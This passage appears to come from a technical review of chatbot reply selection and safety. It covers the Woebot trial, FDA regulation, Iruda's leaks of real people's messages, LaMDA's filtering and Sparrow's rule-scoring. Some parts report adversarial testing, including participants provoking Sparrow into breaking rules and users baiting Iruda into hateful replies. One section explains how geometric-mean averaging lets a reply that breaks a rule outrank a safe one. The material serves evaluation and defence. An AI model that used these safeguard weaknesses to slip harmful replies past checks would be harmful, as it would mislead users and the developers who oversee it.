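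Users who were understood more often were no more satisfied with the chatbot or attached to it. The trial was too small to rule out modest differences, and Campellone and colleagues report no significance tests. The trial's listed outcomes did not include changes in depression or anxiety. Participants also found it hard to tell the versions apart. In the generative group, 66% correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the rules-based group. If those were the only two options, about two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative version.

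### Zero failures in 2,207 replies

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented characters without provoking a violation. Afterwards, two members of the study team graded each of the 2,207 replies that the model generated for participants, and the principal investigator settled any disagreement. Every reply passed, which meant that it gave no advice or diagnosis, used no offensive language and did not answer an off-topic question.

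The reviewers marked four replies as undesirable in other ways. Three came from a single session in which a user wrote in Spanish and the model answered in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they felt hungover. The model named heavy drinking as the usual cause and added that it can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

A sample with no failures still leaves room for some. Suppose each reply has the same probability $p$ of breaking a guardrail, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in 2,207 replies is then $(1-p)^{2207}$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

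$$(1-p)^{2207} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2207} \approx 0.00136$$

The data are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.14%, or one reply in 740. Participants received about 27 generated replies each. If 100,000 people used the chatbot at that pace, a 0.14% failure rate would produce roughly 3,700 failures in two weeks.

However, replies to the same person are not independent, because they share a topic, a way of writing and sometimes a mistake, as the three Spanish replies show. Counting people instead of replies avoids this problem. None of the 81 participants saw a failure, and the same calculation with 81 in place of 2,207 gives an upper bound of 3.6%, so as many as one user in 28 might see at least one failure in two weeks. Both bounds assume that future users will be like the participants, who did not include people at high risk of suicide.

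The figures also depend on what counts as a failure. Tessa's reply "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" contains no advice, diagnosis or offensive language and doesn't answer an off-topic question, so it would have passed Woebot's review, as the hangover reply did. The team graded only generated text, so the trial can't be used to compare how often the two versions said something harmful.

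All 15 of the paper's authors worked for Woebot Health, and the guardrail result relies on the company's own grading. The reflection figures depend less on the company's judgement because users judged the reflections. Campellone and colleagues report the Spanish replies as passes in the results but call them "3 instances of a guardrail break" when discussing the trial's limitations. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 100% to 99.86%.

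The result in Woebot's generative arm came from the language model and its checks together, within a conversation whose course Woebot's designers had laid out, so it was not a test of free generation. Campellone and colleagues suggest a further study of how much each guardrail contributes. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) cites tests in which widely used models without such checks answered about one in five clinically sensitive prompts inappropriately, while licensed therapists answered 93% of them appropriately. Those prompts were harder than most of what Woebot's users wrote, so the gap between one in five and Woebot's zero does not measure what the checks achieved.

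### Regulating scripted and generated therapy

Woebot Health retired its app on 30 June 2025, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had announced. Founder Alison Darcy told the health news site STAT that the company did so because it was costly and difficult to meet the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may market a product as a medical device. Aguilar (2025), reporting the interview, adds that this was a problem even before the company began working on generative features. Golden and Aboujaoude also see the closure as reflecting a wider preference for generative systems. A developer who can list every sentence a chatbot might send still has to show that the treatment works, and on Darcy's account, writing every reply in advance did not make approval affordable.

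Yara AI, a generative competitor, closed for a different reason. Co-founder Joe Braidwood shut down the therapy app after deciding it was too dangerous, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025).

On 6 November 2025 an FDA advisory committee considered a hypothetical prescription app that would use a language model to treat adults with major depression at home. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists fabricated statements and missed therapeutic cues among the risks the committee wanted developers to address. For versions sold without a prescription, the committee wanted high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period. Woebot's trial would have been neither independent nor long enough. The committee also discussed the need to keep a product's function from drifting from its intended use after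 it goes on sale, which is close to what happened with Tessa.

FDA official Pamela Scott told the meeting that the agency typically relies on double-blind randomised trials for digital mental-health treatments that don't use AI. Law360 quoted her as saying that generative products may need "additional approaches and special controls".

A month later the FDA cleared a diabetes app called UpDoc, whose maker describes it as the first cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients. According to the law firm Steptoe, a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor, while the language model handles the conversation. The language model therefore doesn't control the dose, which is the riskiest part of the output. The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health.

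In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative medical devices, beginning what it called "a transparent process" of consultation (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes to judge a device by how much harm an error could do and how independently the device acts. According to the law firm Katten, it also proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors. Functions that patients use directly may need stricter controls because patients are less able to spot errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The proposals are not yet binding; Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and poses 26 questions. By early November the FDA had received hundreds of comments and still had to develop its policy, Reuter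 (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*.

American states have acted faster, and their laws differ. Golden and Aboujaoude report that Illinois and Nevada prohibit AI systems from delivering therapy, and that states including Rhode Island and Maine followed in 2026. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires disclosure and privacy safeguards. California and New York require chatbots to detect crises and refer users to help. Many of these laws do not cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use for emotional support.

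Golden and Aboujaoude describe another way a tested chatbot can change without notice. Companies that offer language models over the internet update them continuously, so within a few weeks an evaluation may no longer describe the system people are using. A chatbot's developer could end up in NEDA's position without changing its own software. Golden and Aboujaoude recommend tying each certificate to a particular model version and date, and repeating the evaluation when the model changes. Katten notes that the FDA's paper raises the same issue, since it includes questions about monitoring the underlying model as well as the finished product.

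### Scripted, generative and hybrid chatbots in 2026

Scripted chatbots remain in use. JEM, which offers information and short exercises on body image and eating disorders, has run on websites in Australia and Canada. Users can type to it or choose from buttons and menus. If it can't match a typed message to a prepared answer, it says that it is "just a simple bot", asks the user to try the buttons, and lists crisis services. This avoids Tessa's worst fault, which was to treat every answer as the expected one. Buttons also let a clinician read the reply to every possible input, which free text does not, because a script with 50 buttons has only 50 inputs.

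*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 230 users from JEM's first six months in each country. Average satisfaction was 76 out of 100 in Australia and 79 in Canada, and over 90% of respondents found the information they wanted. Users reported no adverse events. But the respondents chose to take part, and JEM had logged more than 8,000 sessions, so people who disliked it or came to harm may have left without taking the survey. Sharp and her colleagues, who developed JEM, say they did not assess all aspects of safety. JEM has not been tested in a randomised trial, whereas the scripted Tessa reduced young women's concerns about weight and shape in one.

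*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries. Only two reported a formal process for recording adverse events. One was Woebot's trial, and the other tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, with 210 adults. Therabot users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list, but clinicians supervised all of its replies and had to step in 13 times, for example when it gave inappropriate medical advice. The trial therefore tested a generator with human supervision that few services could afford for every message.

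Several systems in the review combine scripts with generation. Clare matches what the user writes to prepared exercises and uses a language model for the conversation around them. Another assistant uses ChatGPT for supportive conversation, but when it detects a high-risk topic such as suicide, it sends a fixed reply with crisis contacts instead. This uses approved wording where a bad sentence could do the most harm and lets the model respond to the kinds of detail that Tessa's script couldn't handle. Sharp and her colleagues suggest a similar mixture for future versions of JEM.

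Olisaeloka and colleagues found that layered designs had the most credible safety records, while the most visible failures came from chatbots that relied mainly on instructions to the model. HopeBot, for instance, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. The comparison between designs is suggestive at best, because most of the studies were small and would have missed many failures. The reviewers call for trials that compare generative chatbots with rule-based ones as well as with waiting lists, as Woebot's did.

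Hybrids also depend on the classifier that decides when to switch to the script. Tessa's crisis module mistook a healthy resolution for a suicidal one, and the researchers lost a user as a result. A classifier that makes the opposite mistake sends a suicidal message to the generator, so the user doesn't get the fixed reply that clinicians wrote.

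## Iruda, a chatbot that answered with real people's messages

Iruda, also known as Lee Luda, was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The Seoul start-up Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, but Scatter Lab suspended it on 12 January after complaints about hateful replies and about messages that seemed to contain strangers' names, addresses and bank details.

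The first version of Iruda, like Gmail's Smart Reply and the original Tessa, could only return stored sentences. Iruda's were private messages that people had sent on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app.

### How Iruda chose a reply

Scatter Lab obtained the messages through two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed users' KakaoTalk chats for signs of affection. It used them in two ways, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* sets out in a summary of the regulator's findings:

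| | Training corpus | Reply database |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 9.4 billion messages | About 100 million messages |
| Whose messages | About 600,000 app users | Women in their twenties |
| Purpose | To train the network | To supply Iruda's replies |

Iruda chose its replies only from the reply database, which was roughly 1% of the size of the training corpus. The network trained on the larger corpus was an encoder, which turns text into numbers and cannot generate text.

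*이루다 Overview*, a set of Hanyang University slides by Yoon on Scatter Lab's technology, describes a selector with two stages. The encoder first retrieved the stored messages that best matched the recent conversation. A second model then scored them, and Iruda sent the message with the highest score. Scatter Lab had tuned this second model on replies that people had labelled for whether they made sense and were specific to the conversation.

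The slides show how an earlier version of Iruda scored stored messages as replies to the question "What should we eat tonight?" "How about jjajangmyeon?" (a noodle dish) scores 0.9, while "Hmm…" scores 0.01. "Wow, me too!" scores 0.6, although it doesn't answer the question.

According to Yoon, the messages Scatter Lab removed from the database included duplicates, low-quality messages and ones that did not suit Iruda's persona. But reading every message would have been impractical. At five seconds each, 100 million messages would take one person almost 70 years of full-time work. So although Iruda chose its replies from a closed list, nobody could be sure what the list contained.

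### Names and addresses in the replies

When a user asked for Iruda's home address, the chatbot sent somebody else's, according to the January 2021 news report *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*. Kim reports in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that replies also contained names and bank account numbers. Choi adds in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that some replies reportedly revealed who held the accounts.

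Iruda could reveal private details because retrieval copies a stored message whole, including any detail that the cleaning missed. The selector also makes such a message easier to find. A good match for "Where do you live?" is a message that somebody sent when a friend asked the same thing, so the user's question works as a search query for addresses. The regulator established that Iruda sent stored sentences, but the claim that users' questions drew out the private ones is an inference from how the selector worked.

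Scatter Lab disputes the leaks. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chea (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021) that the company had removed all letters and numbers from the database. He presumably meant Latin letters, since otherwise no text would have been left. He also said that of about 20 controversial screenshots, 19 were "either manipulated or mosaics". A mosaic is a blurred image, and blurring doesn't show that a screenshot is false, because someone reporting a leaked address would blur it to avoid spreading it further.

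The regulator's findings also count against this defence. In *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, a lawyer's note on the decision, Park (2021) says the regulator found that Scatter Lab had used the messages in the reply database without pseudonymising them, that is, without replacing or removing details that identify people. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because stripping out digits and Latin letters would remove most phone numbers and passwords but leave a name or a neighbourhood written in Korean script. This would not explain the reported account numbers, unless people had spelled them out or the filter had missed them.

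For *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), Cho, Kim and colleagues collected 639 screenshots that users had posted on an Iruda fan forum in the first eight days of January 2021. They report private information in these conversations but don't separate what Iruda revealed from what users typed. The kinds of leaks are therefore well documented, but there is no reliable count of them.

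Smart Reply's engineers had avoided the problem by starting with sentences that many different people had written. Applied to Iruda, their rule would have kept only

$$R_k = \{\, r \in R : N(r) \geq k \,\}$$

where $R$ is the reply database, $N(r)$ is the number of people who had sent message $r$, and $k$ is a threshold such as 100. Almost no home address would have passed. The rule would also have removed most of the odd, specific messages that made Iruda sound like a person, so it would have cost Scatter Lab more than it cost Google.

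People may recognise a message they exchanged even if it contains no names. According to Asia Business Daily's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*, some users said that when they mentioned an ex-partner's pet name for them, Iruda replied in a tone similar to the ex-partner's. This could be a coincidence, since many couples write to each other in similar ways, but users could not check.

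### Where the hateful replies came from

Screenshots quoted in the AI Incident Database show Iruda answering a question about lesbians with "they give me the creeps" and one about Black people with "they look disgusting". If the screenshots are genuine, people had typed both sentences in private chats, because Iruda could not write its own. Scatter Lab gave a similar explanation at the time, saying that on topics related to prejudice the chatbot only repeated what it had heard.

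The screenshots don't show what the original writers meant. "They look disgusting" doesn't name a group, and its author may have been talking about food. In that case, the sentence was harmless until the selector placed it after a question about Black people, much as Tessa's script placed ordinary praise after "Don't eat". If the author was talking about Black people, the fault was in the pool, and deleting the message would have corrected it.

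Iruda could also have endorsed a hateful remark without using a hateful word, by replying "me too" or "I think so too." Such replies make sense after almost any opinion. Yoon describes a selector tuned to choose sensible and specific replies, but does not mention testing whether an opinion deserved agreement. That Iruda could have endorsed hateful remarks this way is an inference from the selector's training. The two screenshots above show Iruda answering questions, not agreeing with a user's insult.

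Before launch, Scatter Lab had tried to prevent offensive replies by barring Iruda from using biased and violent keywords, which it picked out from conversations in a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people. Kim Jong-youn told Chea that this was not enough once 820,000 people were talking to the chatbot. Even a longer list would probably have missed "they look disgusting", which looks offensive only when read with the question it answered.

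Some users set out to provoke such replies. Cho and colleagues classed 104 of the 639 posts they studied as "double-faced", which usually meant that the user was friendly in the chat but mocked Iruda in the post's title. When these users revealed nothing about themselves, they were usually asking malicious questions about sexism and other social issues. The sample can't show how common hateful replies were, since users chose which conversations to post. But it suggests that developers should expect people to search a large pool of unread sentences for the worst ones.

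### The penalty, the deletion and the court case

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced on 28 April 2021 that it had found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) divides this into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million. The total is about 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages were in the training corpus.

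The commission's main finding, on consent, was that users could not have foreseen the chatbot from the apps' privacy policies, which listed "new service development" as a purpose. Scatter Lab had treated logging in as agreement. According to Park, the commission also doubted that users had agreed to a service that might reveal their conversations to others, a risk that retrieval creates directly. The other people in the chats had not been asked at all, as Kim points out in the report on Kakao.

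Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists further violations. Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, about 200,000 of them by Yonhap's count. It had also kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. Separately from the chatbot, Scatter Lab had posted 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences alongside its AI models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from October 2019 to January 2021. The sentences included 22 first names and 34 place names.

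Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports that on 15 January 2021, three days after suspending Iruda, Scatter Lab promised to discard the reply database and the trained network once the investigations ended. By August it was telling Chea that it had erased all the databases and conversations collected for Iruda. Yoon's post-relaunch slides still list ten billion KakaoTalk messages from Science of Love as a data source, but do not specify when Scatter Lab collected them or whether the new Iruda used them.

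Users also sued, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). The court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot counted as scientific research, which would have made consent unnecessary. It awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Even the lowest award was nearly 600 times the regulator's penalty per person. Scatter Lab has appealed.

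### Why Iruda 2.0 wrote its own replies

Kim Jong-youn said Scatter Lab changed the design because even strict filtering would not be enough if people could not accept the use of their remaining messages. The company would train the new Iruda to say only "completely new sentences". For example, if the data contained "I'm still doing this", the chatbot might say "I'm working hard".

Iruda 2.0 launched in October 2022 with a generative model called Luda Gen 1. Yoon compares it with the selection model that it replaced:

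| | Selection model | Luda Gen 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A stored reply | A newly written reply |
| Parameters (learned numbers) | 130 million | 2.3 billion |
| Conversation it could take into account | 15 turns | 30 turns |

Yoon notes that a small selection model can converse well if its database is good, though curating the database is expensive. A generator avoids that expense, but developers have to train it for safety.

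After the redesign, Iruda no longer looked up a person's message and sent it. The company said that the new design fundamentally blocked sentences written by humans, according to Lee in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. This can't be literally true, because any natural chatbot will sometimes say "I'm hungry", which many people have typed. A generator can also still memorise a passage from its training data and reproduce it. Ruling that out would require checking each reply against the training data.

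Scatter Lab also pseudonymised the training data, had three people judge whether examples were discriminatory, and introduced penalties for abusive users. A classifier looked for sexual, aggressive or biased messages. When it found one, Iruda either avoided the subject or gave a prepared reply such as "Isn't that a prejudice?", according to Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*. So for the messages most likely to cause trouble, the generative Iruda went back to using a short list of replies that staff could read.

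The company reported that 99.56% of a random sample of replies were safe, against a target of 99%. Lee gives neither the size of the sample nor the definition of "safe". The remaining 0.44% is one reply in 227. If each reply carried that risk independently, a user who received 300 replies would have a chance of

$$1 - 0.9956^{300} \approx 0.73$$

of seeing at least one unsafe reply. Some users reached 300 exchanges on their first day. There is no comparable figure for Iruda 1.0, so the result can't show how much safer the new version was. Scatter Lab also reported that users talked about 40% more each week than with a "previous model", but Lee doesn't identify that model, and the figure measures engagement, not safety.

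Scatter Lab continued to have trouble with harmful content after its chatbots began writing new sentences. Its later character chatbot, Zeta, generated sexual conversations involving underage characters, as Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026) reported in October. In response, the company planned to limit young users to three hours a day and block harmful conversations. In November it set up a safety team under Kim Jong-youn, according to Edaily's *스캐터랩, 대표 직속 안전 전담팀 신설…제타 이용자 보호 체계 강화* (2026).

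### Deleting a message from a database or a model

Suppose a woman learns that one of Iruda's stored messages contains her address. An engineer can delete the message from the reply database, then search to confirm that it is gone. If there are no other copies, Iruda 1.0 can never send it again, whatever a user types. Deleting the message doesn't undo the network's training on her chats, but the network can't write out her address because it can only score messages.

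Luda Gen 1 has no such entry to delete. Training mixes the influence of all the messages across the model's 2.3 billion parameters. Engineers can prompt the model for the address, but if it doesn't appear, they know only that those prompts didn't work. They can also block the address in the output, but whatever the model has memorised stays in place. The sure remedy is to train a new model without the message. In January 2021 Scatter Lab argued that its trained network posed "absolutely no risk" because it stored data as numbers. That argument was fair for a network that only scores replies, but it would not hold for one that writes them.

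Retrieval has the advantage only for messages that somebody finds. Park notes that identifying every personal detail in free text is very difficult in practice. If one in 1,000 of Iruda's 100 million stored messages identified someone, and a filter caught 99% of those, 1,000 would remain, and the right question could bring up any of them word for word. A generator trained on the same messages would probably reproduce far fewer, since models tend to memorise text that recurs in their training data, and most private messages occur once. But nobody could say in advance which ones it had memorised.

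Scatter Lab could have deleted the data of people who closed their accounts, but the commission found that it had not. The friend who received the woman's address might never have used Science of Love, and in that case would have had no reason to ask whether Iruda was repeating the conversation.

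## LaMDA and Sparrow, which generated several replies and then chose one

While Scatter Lab was replacing Iruda's stored messages with newly written ones, researchers at Google and its sister company DeepMind were building chatbots that wrote several replies to each message and showed only the one with the highest score. These systems had no database of replies to review in advance, so the developers had to rely on the selector and training. LaMDA and Sparrow, both from 2022, combined the two in different ways.

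### From stored replies to fresh samples

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) adopted sample-and-rank from Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, for its baseline. The baseline model draws 16 replies independently and shows the one with the highest score, which depends on the reply's length and the probability the model gave it.

This kind of selector picks a likely reply, which may not make sense. In a sample chat from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Meena says it is putting off writing a paper and a moment later asks the human, "What's your paper on?"

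Facebook's BlenderBot, also from 2020, brought back retrieval. Its developers thought that generators tended to write dull, repetitive replies and that stored human messages were livelier, according to *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021). They tried combining the two methods in retrieve-and-refine, which looks up a stored reply and, according to *Distilling the Knowledge of Large-scale Generative Models into Retrieval Models* (2021), adds it to the generator's input.

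*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) compared retrieval, generation and the mixture in conversations with people. Generation and the mixture both beat retrieval. The mixture, which drew on a database of human messages, also beat plain generation at first, but this advantage disappeared once the developers set a minimum length for the generator's replies.

### LaMDA's filter and ranking

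LaMDA used one model, with up to 137 billion parameters, both to write replies and to rate them. After the model wrote a candidate, the software added the name of a quality, such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and read the probability the model gave to each rating. Rating each quality took only a few extra tokens.

Crowdworkers provided the ratings. For quality, they held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and five other people labelled each reply. A reply was sensible if it made sense in context, specific if it would not fit many other conversations, and interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention. "Me too" is a sensible but unspecific reply to "I love Eurovision". For safety, crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations, sometimes deliberately trying to provoke bad replies, and three people checked each reply against a list of safety objectives.

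LaMDA then chose a reply in two steps. It dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and it ranked the others by

$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Take the pharmacy customer who asks whether to take two blood pressure tablets tonight. With invented scores and a safety threshold of 0.8, four candidates might compare like this:

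| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take both! My grandfather always did, and he lived to 97." | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.30 |
| "Don't take two together. Your pharmacist can tell you what to do next." | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| "Mornings are easy to lose track of." | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.05 |
| "I'm not sure." | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.47 |

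The grandfather story has the highest ranking score, but the filter removes it first, so the customer gets the second reply. If safety were instead a fourth term in the formula, the story would win by 4.60 to 4.47, because its wit would make up for its danger. The threshold excludes any reply that the classifier scores as unsafe, however witty it is.

### When no candidate passes

Suppose the customer now writes, "Just tell me how many I can take at once." The four new drafts have safety scores of 0.62, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.31. All of them fail, so there are no drafts left to rank. Thoppilan and colleagues state no rule for this case.

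If every draft fails the safety threshold, a developer could show the least unsafe one, but the threshold would then exclude nothing in the conversations where it was most needed. The system could also generate more drafts, which helps if safe ones are uncommon. If one draft in 20 would pass, a batch of 16 contains no safe draft about 44% of the time ($0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$), and a second batch reduces this to 19%. If the generator almost never writes a safe reply to the user's message, extra batches only delay the answer.

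The remaining option is to abstain. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had already added a fixed fallback to BlenderBot so that it always had a reply to send.

### What LaMDA gained

The largest LaMDA model improved on every measure of quality and safety:

| Share of replies that were | Before tuning | After quality and safety tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% |
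| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% |

The share of unsafe replies fell from 12% to 5.4%. Making the model bigger had helped much less. Before tuning, the 2-billion-parameter model gave safe replies 84.8% of the time, about three points less than a model nearly 70 times its size. With the complete LaMDA method, the small model reached 93.8%.

The table does not isolate the effect of selection, because the untuned model also chose among candidates, using sample-and-rank, and the tuned model had also learned from dialogue that LaMDA's own classifiers had filtered. The 1,458 turns in the safety test came from the same kind of provocation as the training data. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the people who tried to provoke LaMDA found common faults and missed rare ones.

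One of the examples chosen for the LaMDA paper is a request for help losing weight fast, the subject on which Tessa failed. The untuned model advised, "I would start out with just drinking water and try running", while LaMDA warned against crash diets.

Ranking can't correct a mistake that all the candidates share, so LaMDA could also rewrite a draft. In one conversation, it first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, whose career was over before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions. A second step searched for the two names, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement. With this step, known sources supported 73.2% of replies that made factual claims.

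### Sparrow's eight candidates

DeepMind's Sparrow answered factual questions and could show evidence from the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) built it from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. For each message, Sparrow wrote four replies without searching. It also wrote two search queries, took two results from each, and wrote one reply based on each result. The choice among these eight candidates also determined whether the user saw any evidence.

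Two reward models scored the candidates. One predicted which reply people would prefer. The other estimated the probability that Sparrow had followed each of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". If $s$ is a reply's preference score, $\bar{s}$ is the average preference score on a set of test replies, and $q_i$ is the probability that the reply follows rule $i$ of $n$, the combined score is

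$$R = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + e^{\bar{s}}} \times \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i \right)^{1/n}$$

The first factor is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to this reply and an average one. An average reply gets 0.5, and a reply two points above average gets 0.88. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is the $n$th root of the product of all $n$ scores.

Separate rules made violations easier to detect. In a test on 538 conversations, a classifier that considered each rule in turn reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for one trained to detect any violation. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5. Human raters also agreed more often about specific rules than about whether a conversation was harmful in general.

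### How averaging hides a broken rule

The drawback of the geometric mean is that every rule a reply follows softens the penalty for the one it breaks. Suppose a reply almost certainly breaks one rule, with a score of 0.05, and follows all the others, with scores of 0.99:

| Number of rules | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 23 | 0.87 |

With 23 rules, a reply that breaks one scores $(0.99^{22} \times 0.05)^{1/23} \approx 0.87$. A reply that follows every rule scores 0.99, so breaking one lowers the score by only about 12%.

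A popular reply can easily make up that much. Sparrow had a rule against giving medical advice. Say one draft tells the pharmacy's customer what dose to take, and people like it, so its preference score is two points above average. A second draft refers the customer to a pharmacist and is one point above average. The scores are

$$0.881 \times 0.869 \approx 0.77 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.731 \times 0.99 \approx 0.72$$

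The draft that breaks the rule wins. It would lose only if its score for that rule fell below about 0.014, which means the classifier would have to assign a probability of almost 99% to the violation.

Using the lowest rule score instead of the mean would fix this example, because the first draft would fall to 0.04 while the second stayed at 0.72. Glaese and colleagues used the worst rule's score when they tested how well the classifier detected violations, but not when they ranked replies. With the lowest score, a single false alarm is enough to give a good reply a low ranking. If each of 23 rules wrongly flagged 2% of good drafts, independently of the others, 37% of good drafts would get at least one flag. A threshold for each rule would filter drafts as LaMDA's single threshold did for safety as a whole, but with that many false alarms it would also leave no drafts to choose from more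 often.

### Sparrow under attack

To measure rule-breaking, Glaese and colleagues gave each participant one rule and asked them to get Sparrow to break it. Participants succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow and its untrained version did about equally badly on the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice.

Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons why Sparrow broke its rules on medical advice and stereotypes. Sparrow often found web pages that supported a medical answer or a stereotype. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being. Many of the people who supplied the preference data had never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded replies that broke them. Averaging the rule scores could also have let such replies through, though the researchers don't list this as a cause.

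When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. The researchers compared versions with different training and different numbers of candidates:

| Training | Fewer candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 70% (one candidate) | 71% |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 57% (one candidate) | 76% |
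| Reinforcement learning | 68% (two candidates) | 78% |

The model with instructions gained only one point from reranking, but it gave evidence for 88% of the questions that needed it, up from 70%. An answer can be supported by a web page and still be wrong if the page is wrong. In a small separate check, the researchers rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

With reinforcement learning and reranking combined, Sparrow produced the replies people preferred most often and broke rules least often when people tried to make it do so. Reranking made the replies more popular however the model had been trained, and both kinds of training reduced violations. The two methods complement each other because training changes which drafts the model tends to write, and reranking chooses the best of them.

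What the developers reward matters more than how they apply the reward. Reinforcement learning on preferences alone made Sparrow's replies more popular but also more likely to break rules, until the researchers added the rule scores and examples of attacks to the training.

Some faults are visible only across many replies, so a selector that scores replies one at a time cannot correct them. A chatbot asked about notable scientists might name a man every time without breaking a rule against stereotypes. On ambiguous questions designed to reveal such bias, reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means always choosing the stereotype.

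### Steering each word instead of choosing a reply

A developer whose pools contain too few good drafts can intervene earlier, while the model is writing. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a language model a second output, which estimates for every possible next token whether it would keep the reply acceptable. The system multiplies the two probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

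$$P(x_t) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x_t) \times P_{\text{class}}(x_t)^{\gamma}$$

Here $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability for token $x_t$, $P_{\text{class}}$ is the probability that the token is acceptable, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the classifier affects the result. Suppose a reply begins "You are", and the only possible next words are "pathetic", with probability 0.7, and "upset", with probability 0.3. If the classifier gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the probability of "pathetic" falls to 0.21 with $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 5$, the value the researchers used for safety, it is almost zero.

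They tested several methods on toxic comments from Wikipedia, to which the base model tended to reply in kind. FUDGE, an older steering method, consults a separate classifier before each word, and PACER does the same and then reranks the finished replies. A safety classifier graded the results:

| Method | Replies graded safe | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.7% | 0.23 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 0.25 |
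| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 3.73 |
| DIRECTOR, base model's weights frozen | 77.5% | 0.52 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.32 |

Arora and colleagues attribute the gap between reranking and DIRECTOR to reranking's need for a good candidate in the pool. Their appendix strengthens this explanation. There they write that the reranker used the same classifier that graded the results, although they call the grader independent in the main text. If the appendix is right, the reranker should have found a reply the grader would accept whenever the pool contained one, so its 25.4% failure rate would be roughly the share of prompts for which the pool had no such reply. The candidates came from beam search, which often returns near-copies of one sentence, so more varied drafts might have reduced the failures.

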